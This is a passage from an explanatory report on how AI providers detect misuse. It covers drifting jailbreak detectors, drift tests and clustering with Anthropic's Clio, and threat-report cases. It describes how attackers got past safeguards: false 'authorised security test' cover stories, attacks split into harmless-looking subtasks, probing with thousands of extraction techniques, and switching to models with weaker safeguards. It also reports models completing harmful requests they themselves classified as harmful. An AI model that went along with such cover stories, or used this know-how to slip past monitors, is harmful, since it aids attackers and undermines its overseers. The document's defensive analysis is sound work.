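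Even so, the method could supplement a wording-based detector. In the main dataset, 57% of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed had produced harmful output. The effect-based method found three-quarters of those, or about 43% of all the misses. It produces too many false positives to be used for blocking users or retraining the detector automatically, but analysts could review the prompts it flags and use the confirmed cases to update the detector.

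The system finds new techniques for old aims. It misses prompts that pursue a new aim if the output filter does not recognize that aim as harmful, because those prompts never pass the first step. It also misses jailbreaks written for a single request, because they fail when the system swaps in other requests.

### Newer attacks and changing traffic

The study excludes multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks that work for only one request. It also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. The slow decline it found reflects people sharing public jailbreaks in 2023. Someone deliberately working against a safeguard can move much faster, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6.

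Later studies have mostly compared how detectors perform on familiar and unfamiliar attacks at a single point in time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested detectors on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones that the researchers wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best detector on the public prompts, caught 91.0% of them but only 33.8% of the new ones. Part of the gap may be because the new prompts were harder to detect for reasons other than novelty, since they presented harmful requests as professional work while the public prompts were openly harmful.

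*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of unfamiliar data by training probes on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts and testing them in two ways. The usual test holds back some prompts from every collection, while the stricter test holds back one whole collection. AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher on the usual test. One reason is that probes partly learn to recognize the collection a prompt comes from, which doesn't help with a new one. A provider that tests its detector only on more examples from its training sources will therefore overestimate how well it handles new attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) adds that the usual public test sets do not grow as new jailbreaks appear.

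A detector can also get worse when attackers have changed nothing. Many products now search for relevant documents and add them to the user's question before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding such documents changed a detector's judgement of the same request in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the detector, and most of these changes were from right to wrong. If a provider adds document search to a product, its detectors may start to miss requests they used to flag.

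New formats can also make detectors fire more often. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. When the benchmark wraps prompts in unfamiliar formatting, the main problem is that detectors flag more harmless text. These false alerts could hide missed attacks. If a detector loses 60 true alerts a day to a new technique and gains 60 false ones from a new file format, the daily total stays the same.

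### General models on unfamiliar misuse

A general model used as a judge does not depend on a stock of old jailbreaks, so it might cope better with unfamiliar misuse. In the tests by Mariaccia and colleagues, GPT-4 caught about 87% of both plain and disguised harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. The best specialized product, NVIDIA's NeMo, caught 86% of plain and about 80% of disguised prompts but wrongly flagged 19% of harmless ones. NeMo also relies on a general model, the older GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. (The study's overall table appears to have the headings for plain and disguised prompts swapped. The figures here follow its breakdown by category.)

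LLM Guard, the open-source detector that missed nearly every plain request, caught about 80% of the disguised ones, more than the general models DeepSeek V3 (60.5%) and Mistral Large (64.4%). Most of the disguises were story-like templates, some from public collections, so LLM Guard may have been trained on similar material. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, because it produced the first version of the labels. The study's overall score gives half its weight to avoiding false positives, so a detector that never fired would still get 0.5 out of 1.

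The study also found that a model can classify a request as harmful and still answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking the same model separately whether each request is harmful could therefore expose some misuse that it fails to refuse.

Training a detector on examples that suit the task still clearly helps. At a false positive rate of 1%, Piet and colleagues' small detector caught 98.0% of their jailbreaks even without retraining, while Meta's ready-made PromptGuard caught 86.9%.

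A compromise is to train a general model on related kinds of harm. Martin and Roger did this when they used examples of cyber harm to prepare a model for spotting dangerous actions by AI agents. Extra cyber examples still helped when they outnumbered examples of the target task 14 to one. A provider with only a few cases of a new misuse could therefore also train on its larger stock of older cases.

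Martin and Roger also found that a model trained to flag cyberattacks began to flag requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, although its instructions mentioned only cyberattacks. These alerts are false positives for a cyberattack detector, but they might give a provider the first sign of a harm that no detector covers. Further training on general instructions made the model follow new questions more reliably, but it also removed most of this overreach. Martin and Roger tested a small set of tasks, mainly on one family of models, so the size of these effects elsewhere is uncertain.

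### A drift test, step by step

Retraining on a fixed schedule may come too late or waste effort, so a provider may prefer to test for drift continuously. One way is to keep a running sum of how far the scores depart from their normal level, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. *SafeDream* (2026) uses it to spot jailbreaks that build up over a conversation. At each turn, the system subtracts the normal level from the risk score and adds the result to the sum. It resets the sum to zero if the sum turns negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a set limit.

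To watch for a fading detector, the provider can add up falls in the score instead. If G is the running sum and s is the average score of flagged fraud requests on day t, then

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + b − s(t) − k).

Here b is the normal average and k is a small allowance for day-to-day variation. In this invented example, b is 0.98, k is 0.005 and the alarm limit is 0.04. The detector flags any request that scores at least 0.90.

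| Day | Average score | Amount added | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | −0.007 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.981 | −0.006 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.968 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.966 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 0.963 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.960 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

The single low score on day 2 has no lasting effect, but five slightly low days in a row trigger the alarm. The average is still well above 0.90 on day 8, so the detector may not have missed anything yet. The decline probably started on day 4, because a change is estimated to begin just after the last reset, which was on day 3. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the same rule to locate the start of an attack within a prompt. A lower limit would trigger the alarm earlier but cause more false alarms. The provider can choose the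 limit by running the test on past weeks when nothing changed.

This version works only if scores fall gradually. If half the fraudsters switch to a technique that scores 0.10, their requests are no longer flagged, and the only change is that the number of alerts falls. The requests that are still flagged average 0.98 as before, so the running sum stays at zero.

### What drift tests miss without labels

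Testing the scores of all traffic avoids this selection problem. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) stores the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference and compares them with the latest 100 or 200. For every possible score, the test calculates the share of each group at or below that score, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the test on 50 streams with no deliberate change and choosing a limit that about 3% of them would exceed.

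The test correctly detected the change in 694 of 800 trials (86.8%). With groups of 100 scores, it raised the alarm after about 40 new prompts on average. But these trials made detection easy, because each stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones.

In the earlier invented service, only 100 of 100,000 daily conversations are misuse. Even if all 100 went from very high to very low scores, the two days' shares would differ by only about 0.001. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.004 between two days of that size. The test would probably miss the change unless the provider first narrowed the traffic to a group where misuse is more common.

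Mixed traffic also causes false alarms. In one of Leong's experiments, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent when the harmless prompts were more varied, unless he recalibrated the test on similar traffic.

Even a correct alarm shows only that the scores have changed. The cause could be fraudsters who found new wording, or students who began asking about fraud for a course. One of Leong's own test sets, for example, hid harmful passages in long texts. The software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so the detector received only harmless filler in 200 of the 300 examples. The scores still changed, and the test raised alarms.

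With correct labels, a provider can measure a detector's errors directly. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a running sum that compares a model's predicted probabilities with what turned out to be true. Even with labels, this method takes longer to raise an alarm when a new type of case appears only occasionally. Providers seldom have such labels for misuse, so when a method that doesn't use labels raises an alarm, someone has to read a sample of the conversations to find out whether the detector has become less accurate.

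Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, ask the narrower question of whether a stream of attacks comes from any known method. Their test uses the model's internal activity to measure how unusual each prompt would be for each known attack method. It averages these scores over the last ten prompts and picks the method that fits best. It raises an alarm if the best fit is poor three times in a row, so a switch from one known method to another should rarely trigger it.

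The researchers hid each of 11 attack methods in turn and treated it as new. The test detected 46% of switches to the hidden method, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method. The detection rate closely tracked how different the hidden method was from its nearest known relative, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 methods, so new attacks that resembled old ones usually went undetected.

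Every prompt in these streams was an attack, so something else would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic. If the existing detectors did this, the attacks they missed would never reach the test.

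## How can usage data reveal misuse that no detector was built for?

A provider can look for misuse that its detectors miss by sampling all its traffic, flagged or not, and sorting the sample by what people are doing. No team could read that much text, so a model has to read it first. The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents the tool's design, its prompts and some of its results.

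### From conversations to labelled groups

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version, reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what the user is asking for. Each answer is at most two sentences and is supposed to leave out names and other identifying details. Clio also records simpler attributes, such as the language and the number of turns.

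A separate model then turns each summary into a vector of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they share few words. Clio groups the vectors with a standard method called k-means. The operators choose the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centre points among the vectors. It then assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors, repeating until the groups stop changing.

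If k is too low, a small campaign ends up in a larger group of similar but harmless requests. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they would help someone work out how much coordinated activity can happen before it forms its own group.

To label a group, a larger model reads 50 summaries from the group and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a short description and a name of at most ten words. Seeing the neighbouring summaries helps it choose a specific name, such as "Generate blog spam for gambling websites", over a vague one. Because a run can produce thousands of groups, Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each group to the best fit, and repeats these steps until only a few dozen categories remain at the top. Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a map and colour the groups by attributes such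 as language or growth rate.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, at 2024 prices. Ten million conversations would cost about $4,900, so expense is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large provider.

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 broad categories. On a similar set about harmful topics, it sorted 84% correctly into 18 categories. They attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write harmful examples, which lowered the quality of the second set, and part to overlapping categories. They also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

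### Safety runs and research runs

Anthropic uses Clio both to study how people use Claude and to enforce its rules, with different privacy protections for each purpose. In a research run, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, a model checks the labels of the remaining groups for private information, and analysts see only labels and totals. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from this kind of output, gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one too small to keep.

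Safety runs have no minimum group size and no privacy check on the labels. They can therefore show a scam run from only three accounts, which would probably disappear from a research run. Staff can link the results to individual accounts, and a small number of authorised reviewers can read the conversations behind a suspicious group. Anthropic's published privacy tests examined the output of research runs, so they don't apply to safety runs.

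The safety runs cover the free and Pro versions of the Claude website and part of the traffic from developers who connect their own software to Claude. They exclude some accounts, including trusted organisations with no-retention agreements.

### What the safety runs found

In late September 2024, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce search-engine spam. Many of the accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the rules prohibit coordinated abuse across accounts. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the network appeared on Clio's map as an "island", a group set apart from the popular uses. Anthropic already had keyword lists and classifiers for spam, but the accounts seemed to have worded their prompts to avoid them.

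Anthropic already had detectors for this aim, but they missed the network because the evidence was spread over many conversations, each harmless by itself. A better classifier for single conversations would have had the same problem.

Clio also found a large group of conversations in which many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban people for a single violation of its rule against explicit role-play, but it removed these accounts because they were acting together. In a third case, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues report that simple text matching would have missed several of these attempts because their formats varied. Clio could still group them because it compares the meaning of summaries of the conversations.

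Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects new risks. After Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, staff used Clio's results to refine the safeguards and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues don't report finding any new type of misuse, however.

Before the 2024 US election, Claude checked whether each conversation related, even loosely, to US politics or voting. Clio then grouped the ones that did. Most groups that the researchers describe were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Some needed a closer look, which led Anthropic to remove accounts. Most of the activity behind the removals was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited.

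These cases show that grouping can find misuse that existing detectors miss. They are weaker evidence that it can find harms nobody has thought of, because Anthropic already had a rule against each type of misuse described. The published descriptions also omit how many accounts were involved, how long they had been active, and how many suspicious groups were harmless. Without those numbers, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how often a suspicious group turns out to be real misuse.

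A good cover story can also hide misuse from Clio. If someone asks for malicious code and presents it as a school exercise, Clio may summarize the conversation as a school exercise and group it with thousands of real ones.

### Comparing two measures of harm

A provider can also look for gaps by measuring harm in two ways and checking where the results differ. Tamkin and colleagues did this with 500,000 conversations from the two weeks up to 13 November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a "concern score" from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (in need of immediate review). For each group of conversations, the researchers compared the average score with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

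The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together perfectly. Squaring this gives about 0.5, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The groups where the two measures disagree are the useful ones for finding misuse that no detector was built for.

| | Few flags | Many flags |
|---|---|---|
| **High concern score** | Possible detection gap, such as translations of explicit content | Both measures indicate harm |
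| **Low concern score** | Harmless, or missed by both measures | Possible false positives, such as résumés |

The classifiers often failed to flag explicit material when the user asked Claude to translate it. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing a novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a group about role-play with sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Platformer reports that the safety team refined its classifiers after the Clio team told it about the game.

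The classifiers flagged 31% of the conversations in the role-play group, but some of the rest were probably within the rules, because the group's name describes a theme that can be harmless. The unflagged 69% is therefore not a measure of the misuse that the classifiers missed. Claude may also have refused some of the unflagged requests. To find out which requests succeeded, the provider would have to examine the answers too, as Piet and colleagues did when they judged prompts by their effect.

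Averages can hide a gap as well. Suppose 1,000 conversations form one group, and ten of them deserve a score of 5 while the rest deserve a 1. The group's average is

(10 × 5 + 990 × 1) / 1,000 = 1.04.

An analyst would take a group with a low average score for harmless, even if it contained a few high scores. The researchers left every group with an average below 1.75 out of their chart to make it easier to read. A provider that wants to find small pockets of misuse should therefore also count the high scores in each group.

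### How reliable is the concern score?

Tamkin and colleagues treat the concern score as correct when they call these disagreements classifier errors. To support this, they compared the model's scores with human scores on 200 conversations. The rank correlation was 0.84, so people and the model ranked the conversations similarly by harmfulness.

But half of those conversations came from traffic that Anthropic's automated tools had already flagged, and the other half were random. Mixing the two makes agreement easier, since many of the flagged conversations are obviously worse than the random ones. More importantly, the test contained few harmful but unflagged conversations, which are the ones that matter here. In the invented service described earlier, one conversation in 1,000 was misuse and the detector missed a fifth of it, so a random sample of 100 conversations would have only about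 a 2% chance of including a missed case. Mild violations such as explicit fiction may be more common than misuse was in that example, so the real sample could have included a few. Even so, the test mostly measured how well the model recognises harm that other tools already flag.

The concern score also doesn't measure whether someone broke a rule. The instructions give a 4 to conversations that involve possible self-harm, although the person may need help and may have broken no rule. A request for search keywords would probably get a 1, so the score would have missed the spam network for the same reason the classifiers did. It rates each conversation separately, but repetition across accounts revealed the network.

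When both measures are low, the group may be harmless or both may have missed the harm. Two automated measures can easily miss the same harm, especially if they use similar definitions of it. The overlap between two detectors can help estimate how many cases both missed, but only if their errors are largely unrelated. People could check more independently by reading random conversations from groups of all four types without knowing the scores.

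### Outside researchers and other companies

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that year in which three outside teams designed their own studies with the tool. Each team received grouped results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. None of the teams set out to study misuse. A Stanford laboratory found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Early results from an Oxford laboratory linked warmer behaviour by Claude with more positive users. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found preliminary signs that newer models save programmers more time.

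Even so, the results included violations of Anthropic's rules, such as a group of people who wanted guidance on a prohibited activity. A question about work or emotions can expose misuse because every conversation in the sample is put into a group. Anthropic gave the grouped data to its safeguards team, but it hasn't reported whether the team already knew about these violations.

The outside teams saw most of the groups that described misuse, but Anthropic withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. The *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of groups, depending on the study. These figures are not estimates of misuse, because Anthropic left in most of the groups that described misuse and also reviewed the groups for privacy and quality.

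The appendix also warns that the labels tend to exaggerate harm. Claude's instructions state that labels that "clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", for example. Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one, so Anthropic recommends always allowing the answer "nothing notable". The exaggeration does less damage in a safety run because a reviewer can read the conversations before acting, which the outside teams could not do.

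The size of a group is also a poor measure of how common a behaviour is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and one topic may be split among several of them. About 10% of conversations on the Claude website cover more than one topic, yet each goes into a single group. A suspicious group may therefore double in size between two runs only because the grouping changed. To measure growth, Anthropic advises sorting conversations into fixed categories and using the open-ended groups only to understand what those categories contain. Someone has to define a fixed category before conversations can be sorted into it, so a new misuse has to appear in the open-ended groups first.

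Stronger privacy protection can make small campaigns harder to see. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the released groups. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group in future studies. Outside researchers will see fewer of the small groups in which a new kind of misuse might first appear.

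Other companies have published less about comparable tools. Microsoft monitors its Azure AI models in two stages. Classifiers first label harmful text and images and rate their severity, and a second system then uses those labels to help look for suspicious patterns in each customer's usage. Because this process starts with fixed categories of harm, it is probably better at finding repeated cases of known misuse than at finding a harm with no category. Tamkin and colleagues also cite one study that sorted 80,000 Bing Copilot conversations into 25 categories of use and another that identified 66 common uses from 10,000 ChatGPT conversations. The first was about how people use the product and the second was about bias, so neither was a system for catching misuse.

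### Accounts that behave unusually

Providers can also find suspicious accounts without reading any conversations. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) points out that companies that sell AI through the cloud usually charge by the request, so they already record who used which service and how often. The paper proposes using these records to compare each customer's current use with their past use and with other customers' use.

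Suppose an account normally sends 200 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 40. On a day with 500 requests, it is

(500 − 200) / 40 = 7.5

standard deviations above its usual level, which is far too much to be ordinary variation. A change in the type of request can be just as informative. Javadi and colleagues give the example of a customer that starts to combine face detection with other services. If the same images lead to repeated detections of both faces and placards, the customer may be monitoring protests.

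Comparing an account with its own history doesn't work if the account was opened for misuse, because there is no earlier legitimate use to compare against. It can also miss a patient user who increases activity so slowly that the normal level rises with it. Comparing the account with other customers' accounts could catch both, but this assumes that most customers behave properly. It also fails when a group spreads its work over many accounts and keeps each one close to average.

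The larger problem is that unusual behaviour is often harmless. A company launching a product or a student who has just discovered a model may send 7.5 standard deviations more requests than usual. Javadi and colleagues describe their indicators as signs of possible misuse that somebody should investigate. They didn't test the indicators on real customers, so the number of harmless accounts the method would flag is unknown.

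Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes a security alert that warns a customer when an account takes an administrative action on AI services that it has never taken before, or hasn't taken for a long time. Google Cloud advises the customer to check whether the action was justified and whether the account's real owner took it. The alert is meant to catch intruders in a customer's cloud account, not misuse of a model, but a provider that notices an odd account could sensibly ask the same two questions.

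With Clio's map, too, an analyst has to look at many harmless oddities to find a harmful one. The spam network stood out because its requests were unlike popular ones, but Clio also found groups about dream interpretation, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry".

This kind of monitoring also creates practical and legal problems. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring*, real-time analysis can delay each request by 5 to 20 milliseconds, and a busy service may have to store petabytes of logs. Javadi and colleagues describe a dilemma under European data protection law as it stood in 2020. Monitoring the content of requests could involve sensitive personal data. The provider would probably need each person's explicit consent to process that data, but couldn't tell whom to ask without processing it first. Counting requests raises fewer legal problems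 because the counts are less likely to be personal data.

### One hundred cases in ten million conversations

False alerts become a bigger problem as misuse gets rarer. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million conversations are misuse, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
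| Total | about 10,080 | about 9,989,920 | 10,000,000 |

Only 80 of the 10,080 alerts are real, or about one in 126. That share is much lower than the roughly 7% in the earlier example, even though this detector makes a tenth as many false positives, because misuse is 100 times rarer here. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0008%, or eight in a million.

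If a reviewer spends three minutes on each alert, reading them all takes about 500 hours. Reading a random sample of 200 takes ten hours, but the sample contains fewer than two real cases on average and has a 20% chance of containing none.

Grouping the alerts by account can greatly reduce the work of reviewing them. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 200,000 accounts with 50 conversations each, and ten of these accounts are responsible for all the misuse, with ten cases each. The provider reviews only accounts with at least three alerts. Each of the ten accounts should produce about eight, so it will almost certainly be reviewed. If false alerts fall at random, only about four harmless accounts will have three or more. The reviewer then has about 14 accounts to examine, including the ten responsible for the misuse.

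False alerts don't usually fall at random, though. A person who plays Dungeons & Dragons every week may trigger the same false alert every week. In the extreme case, all 10,000 false alerts could come from 200 players whose every conversation is flagged. The reviewer would then have 210 accounts to examine, still far fewer than 10,080 alerts. Grouping by topic would put most of the players together, so the reviewer could deal with them quickly.

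Grouping by topic also helps when the people behind the misuse use each account only once. Suppose software sorts the 10,080 alerts into 200 groups. Of the 80 real alerts, 60 concern the same scam and end up in one group with 15 false ones. The reviewer reads five alerts from each group. In the scam group, about four of the five will be real, so the reviewer reads the other 70 in that group. After 1,070 alerts, the reviewer has found all 60 scam alerts and probably about two of the other 20 real ones. A reviewer who read 1,070 alerts at random would have found eight or nine real ones.

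The advantage depends on the misuse being repetitive. If the 80 real alerts came from unrelated people with different aims, they would be scattered among the groups, and the reviewer would do no better than with a random sample. Dismissing a whole group is also risky, because someone who disguises a violent plan as a game could be grouped with the players.

The 20 cases that raised no alert are missing from all these groups. To find them, the provider has to group the unflagged traffic too, where they are even rarer. A random sample of 500,000 conversations, the size Tamkin and colleagues used to test their classifiers, would contain only about five of the 100 misuse cases, flagged or not. In their cost estimate, the average group has 100 conversations, so five similar cases would probably end up unnoticed in a larger group. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding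 a single example of extreme misuse.

The provider can improve the odds by narrowing the traffic first, as Anthropic did before the election. If a filter for one subject kept 1% of the 10 million conversations and 90 of the 100 cases, those 90 would be among 100,000 conversations, which might be enough for them to form their own group. But someone would have to guess the right subject in advance.

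## What first exposed new misuse in the published cases?

In principle, sampling, grouping and account statistics can all find misuse that detectors miss. The threat reports that AI companies publish give some idea of what works in practice. They describe operations that a company found and shut down. We can compare these cases on five points, though the reports cover all five for only a few cases: what the people did, what gave the first sign, whether existing detectors fired, how long the activity ran, and what the company built afterwards.

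The cases below come from Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 reports, so they reflect one company's detectors and investigators. This section uses information from OpenAI and Google only where it bears on one of these cases.

### Break-ins presented as security tests

In mid-2025, Anthropic found someone using Claude Code, its tool for writing and running programs with Claude, to steal data and extort the owners. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take and wrote ransom notes that demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The user gave Claude a file of standing instructions that claimed the work was authorised security testing.

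Anthropic staff presumably found the extortion operation through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which analysts look for suspicious activity without waiting for an alert. Anthropic indicates this only indirectly, in a later case in the same report about a Chinese group that attacked Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. It writes that staff found that group through threat hunting "like with the first case", and the extortion operation comes first in the report.

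Anthropic doesn't state whether any detector had flagged the extortion. After banning the accounts, it began developing a classifier for this type of activity and a second detection method, so that its standard enforcement process would catch similar behaviour. That suggests the process had not caught it reliably before, although an alert may have come late or gone unread. The only clue to how long the extortion lasted is the one-month count of victims, whereas the Vietnamese campaign lasted nine months.

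*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, about three months after it identified the extortion. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its members claimed to work for cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate individually, such as scanning a server or checking a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

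According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. An account rule, a build-up of classifier alerts or a watchful analyst would all fit that description. The wording does suggest that persistence gave the group away, and its activity was certainly unusual. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The shorter post that Anthropic published under the same title first gave the rate as thousands per second, then corrected it a day later.)

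Investigators also noticed a large difference between the amount of data going into Claude and the text coming out, because Claude was analysing stolen files. They used this to confirm how the attack worked. An account rule could look for the same imbalance without judging any single request, but it would also flag customers who analyse their own large files.

Anthropic doesn't give a start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the group went unnoticed. The investigation took another ten days, during which Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping an early detection system for automated attacks.

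The extortion and espionage operations used the same cover story. By August, Anthropic had begun work on a classifier in response to the extortion case, but it doesn't report whether the classifier was running in September. The classifier may have missed the espionage campaign, helped to detect it, or not been ready.

### Work spread over many accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for political clients in several countries. Claude wrote replies and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The Hacker News (2025) adds that the business ran at least four separate campaigns and kept a structured file on each invented person to keep the accounts consistent. The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but no post went viral.

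Anthropic doesn't say what first exposed this business or how long the misuse lasted. It lists Clio, summaries of summaries, and classifiers as the methods it used across all the cases in that report, but doesn't say which of them found this one. It calls its threat intelligence work a "safety net" for harms that its standard detection misses, so it is plausible that the detectors missed this business. But in the same passage, Anthropic also credits classifiers with helping to detect the cases. It says that each case informed its wider controls, but doesn't describe a specific detector that it built in response to this one.

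Anthropic found a later operation in Bangladesh through an internal investigation. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power. A program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. The known output of at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts amounts to about 100 batches, or three to four per account if the work was evenly spread. The repetition was therefore barely visible in any one account, though obvious across all 29. After the investigation, Anthropic built detections for this pattern of behaviour because it expected the person to return.

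The largest case by volume involved distillation, or training one AI model on another's answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic prohibits others from covertly distilling Claude. Anthropic attributes one such campaign to people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, and counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Each request contained a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train several versions of Qwen.

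At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is under 860 requests a day per account, which may not stand out among customers whose software calls Claude automatically. The fixed prompt would have made an easy signature once somebody noticed it, but Anthropic doesn't disclose whether it found the campaign this way. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another, so anyone who watched only the banned accounts would have concluded that the users had left.

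Anthropic had already disclosed earlier distillation campaigns in February 2026 and had classifiers to detect them, which it strengthened when it launched Claude Fable 5. It doesn't report how many of the 151 million exchanges those classifiers flagged, or when. It has since made distillation less useful in general. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, and a feature introduced with Fable 5.1 stops new developer accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to expose the original reasoning.

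Outsiders can't easily check the attribution. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies bought access through the same resellers. Anthropic has the best evidence for the accusation, but it competes with Alibaba and so has a commercial interest in making it.

### People who test the safeguards first

Two other distillation cases more closely resemble one in which a detector stops firing. In one, a company that Anthropic doesn't name sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority. The company then ran a larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked.

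If the safeguards recorded those rejections, the record would have shown a burst of alerts followed by a drop. An analyst might have taken the drop as a sign that the company had given up, when it had found what it needed. The useful check would have been to look at the same accounts' accepted requests, especially those that resembled later traffic. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone noticed the test before the larger campaign began, so this isn't a known case of a drop in alerts revealing misuse.

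The other case involves Zhipu, a Chinese developer that trades abroad as Z.ai. It tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable 5, but the model's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to another American company's leading model and the older Claude Opus 4.6 because they judged the safeguards on these models to be weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers. Alerts on Fable 5 from this group would have stopped, so Anthropic had to follow the people across models to see that the project was continuing, partly on another of its own models.

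Attackers can automate this kind of testing. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. These products protected the victims' computers and were separate from Anthropic's own detectors, but the same method could be used against any detector whose verdict an attacker can observe. This possibility makes a short silence after a successful block more suspicious.

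### Tips and public evidence

Outside information exposed several operations whose individual requests looked ordinary. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user had Claude write daily material for a radio station. Most of it read like the work of a local journalist, although the user supplied pro-Russian talking points. Anthropic began its review after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group.

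Claude had refused one request from this user, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user switched to anonymous sources and carried on. Anthropic doesn't state whether the refusal or anything else raised an alert, or how long the work had lasted. Afterwards, Anthropic built automated detections based on the operation's behaviour.

A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to another operation, in Kenya. OpenAI had seen people return to its own platform after earlier misuse. Anthropic investigated and found an account producing political posts in batches of exactly 50. The user asked Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. The same template also produced advertising for shops, so a detector based only on the format would also have flagged commercial work. Anthropic removed the account and built a detection for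 its behaviour, but doesn't say how long the operation had run or mention any earlier alert.

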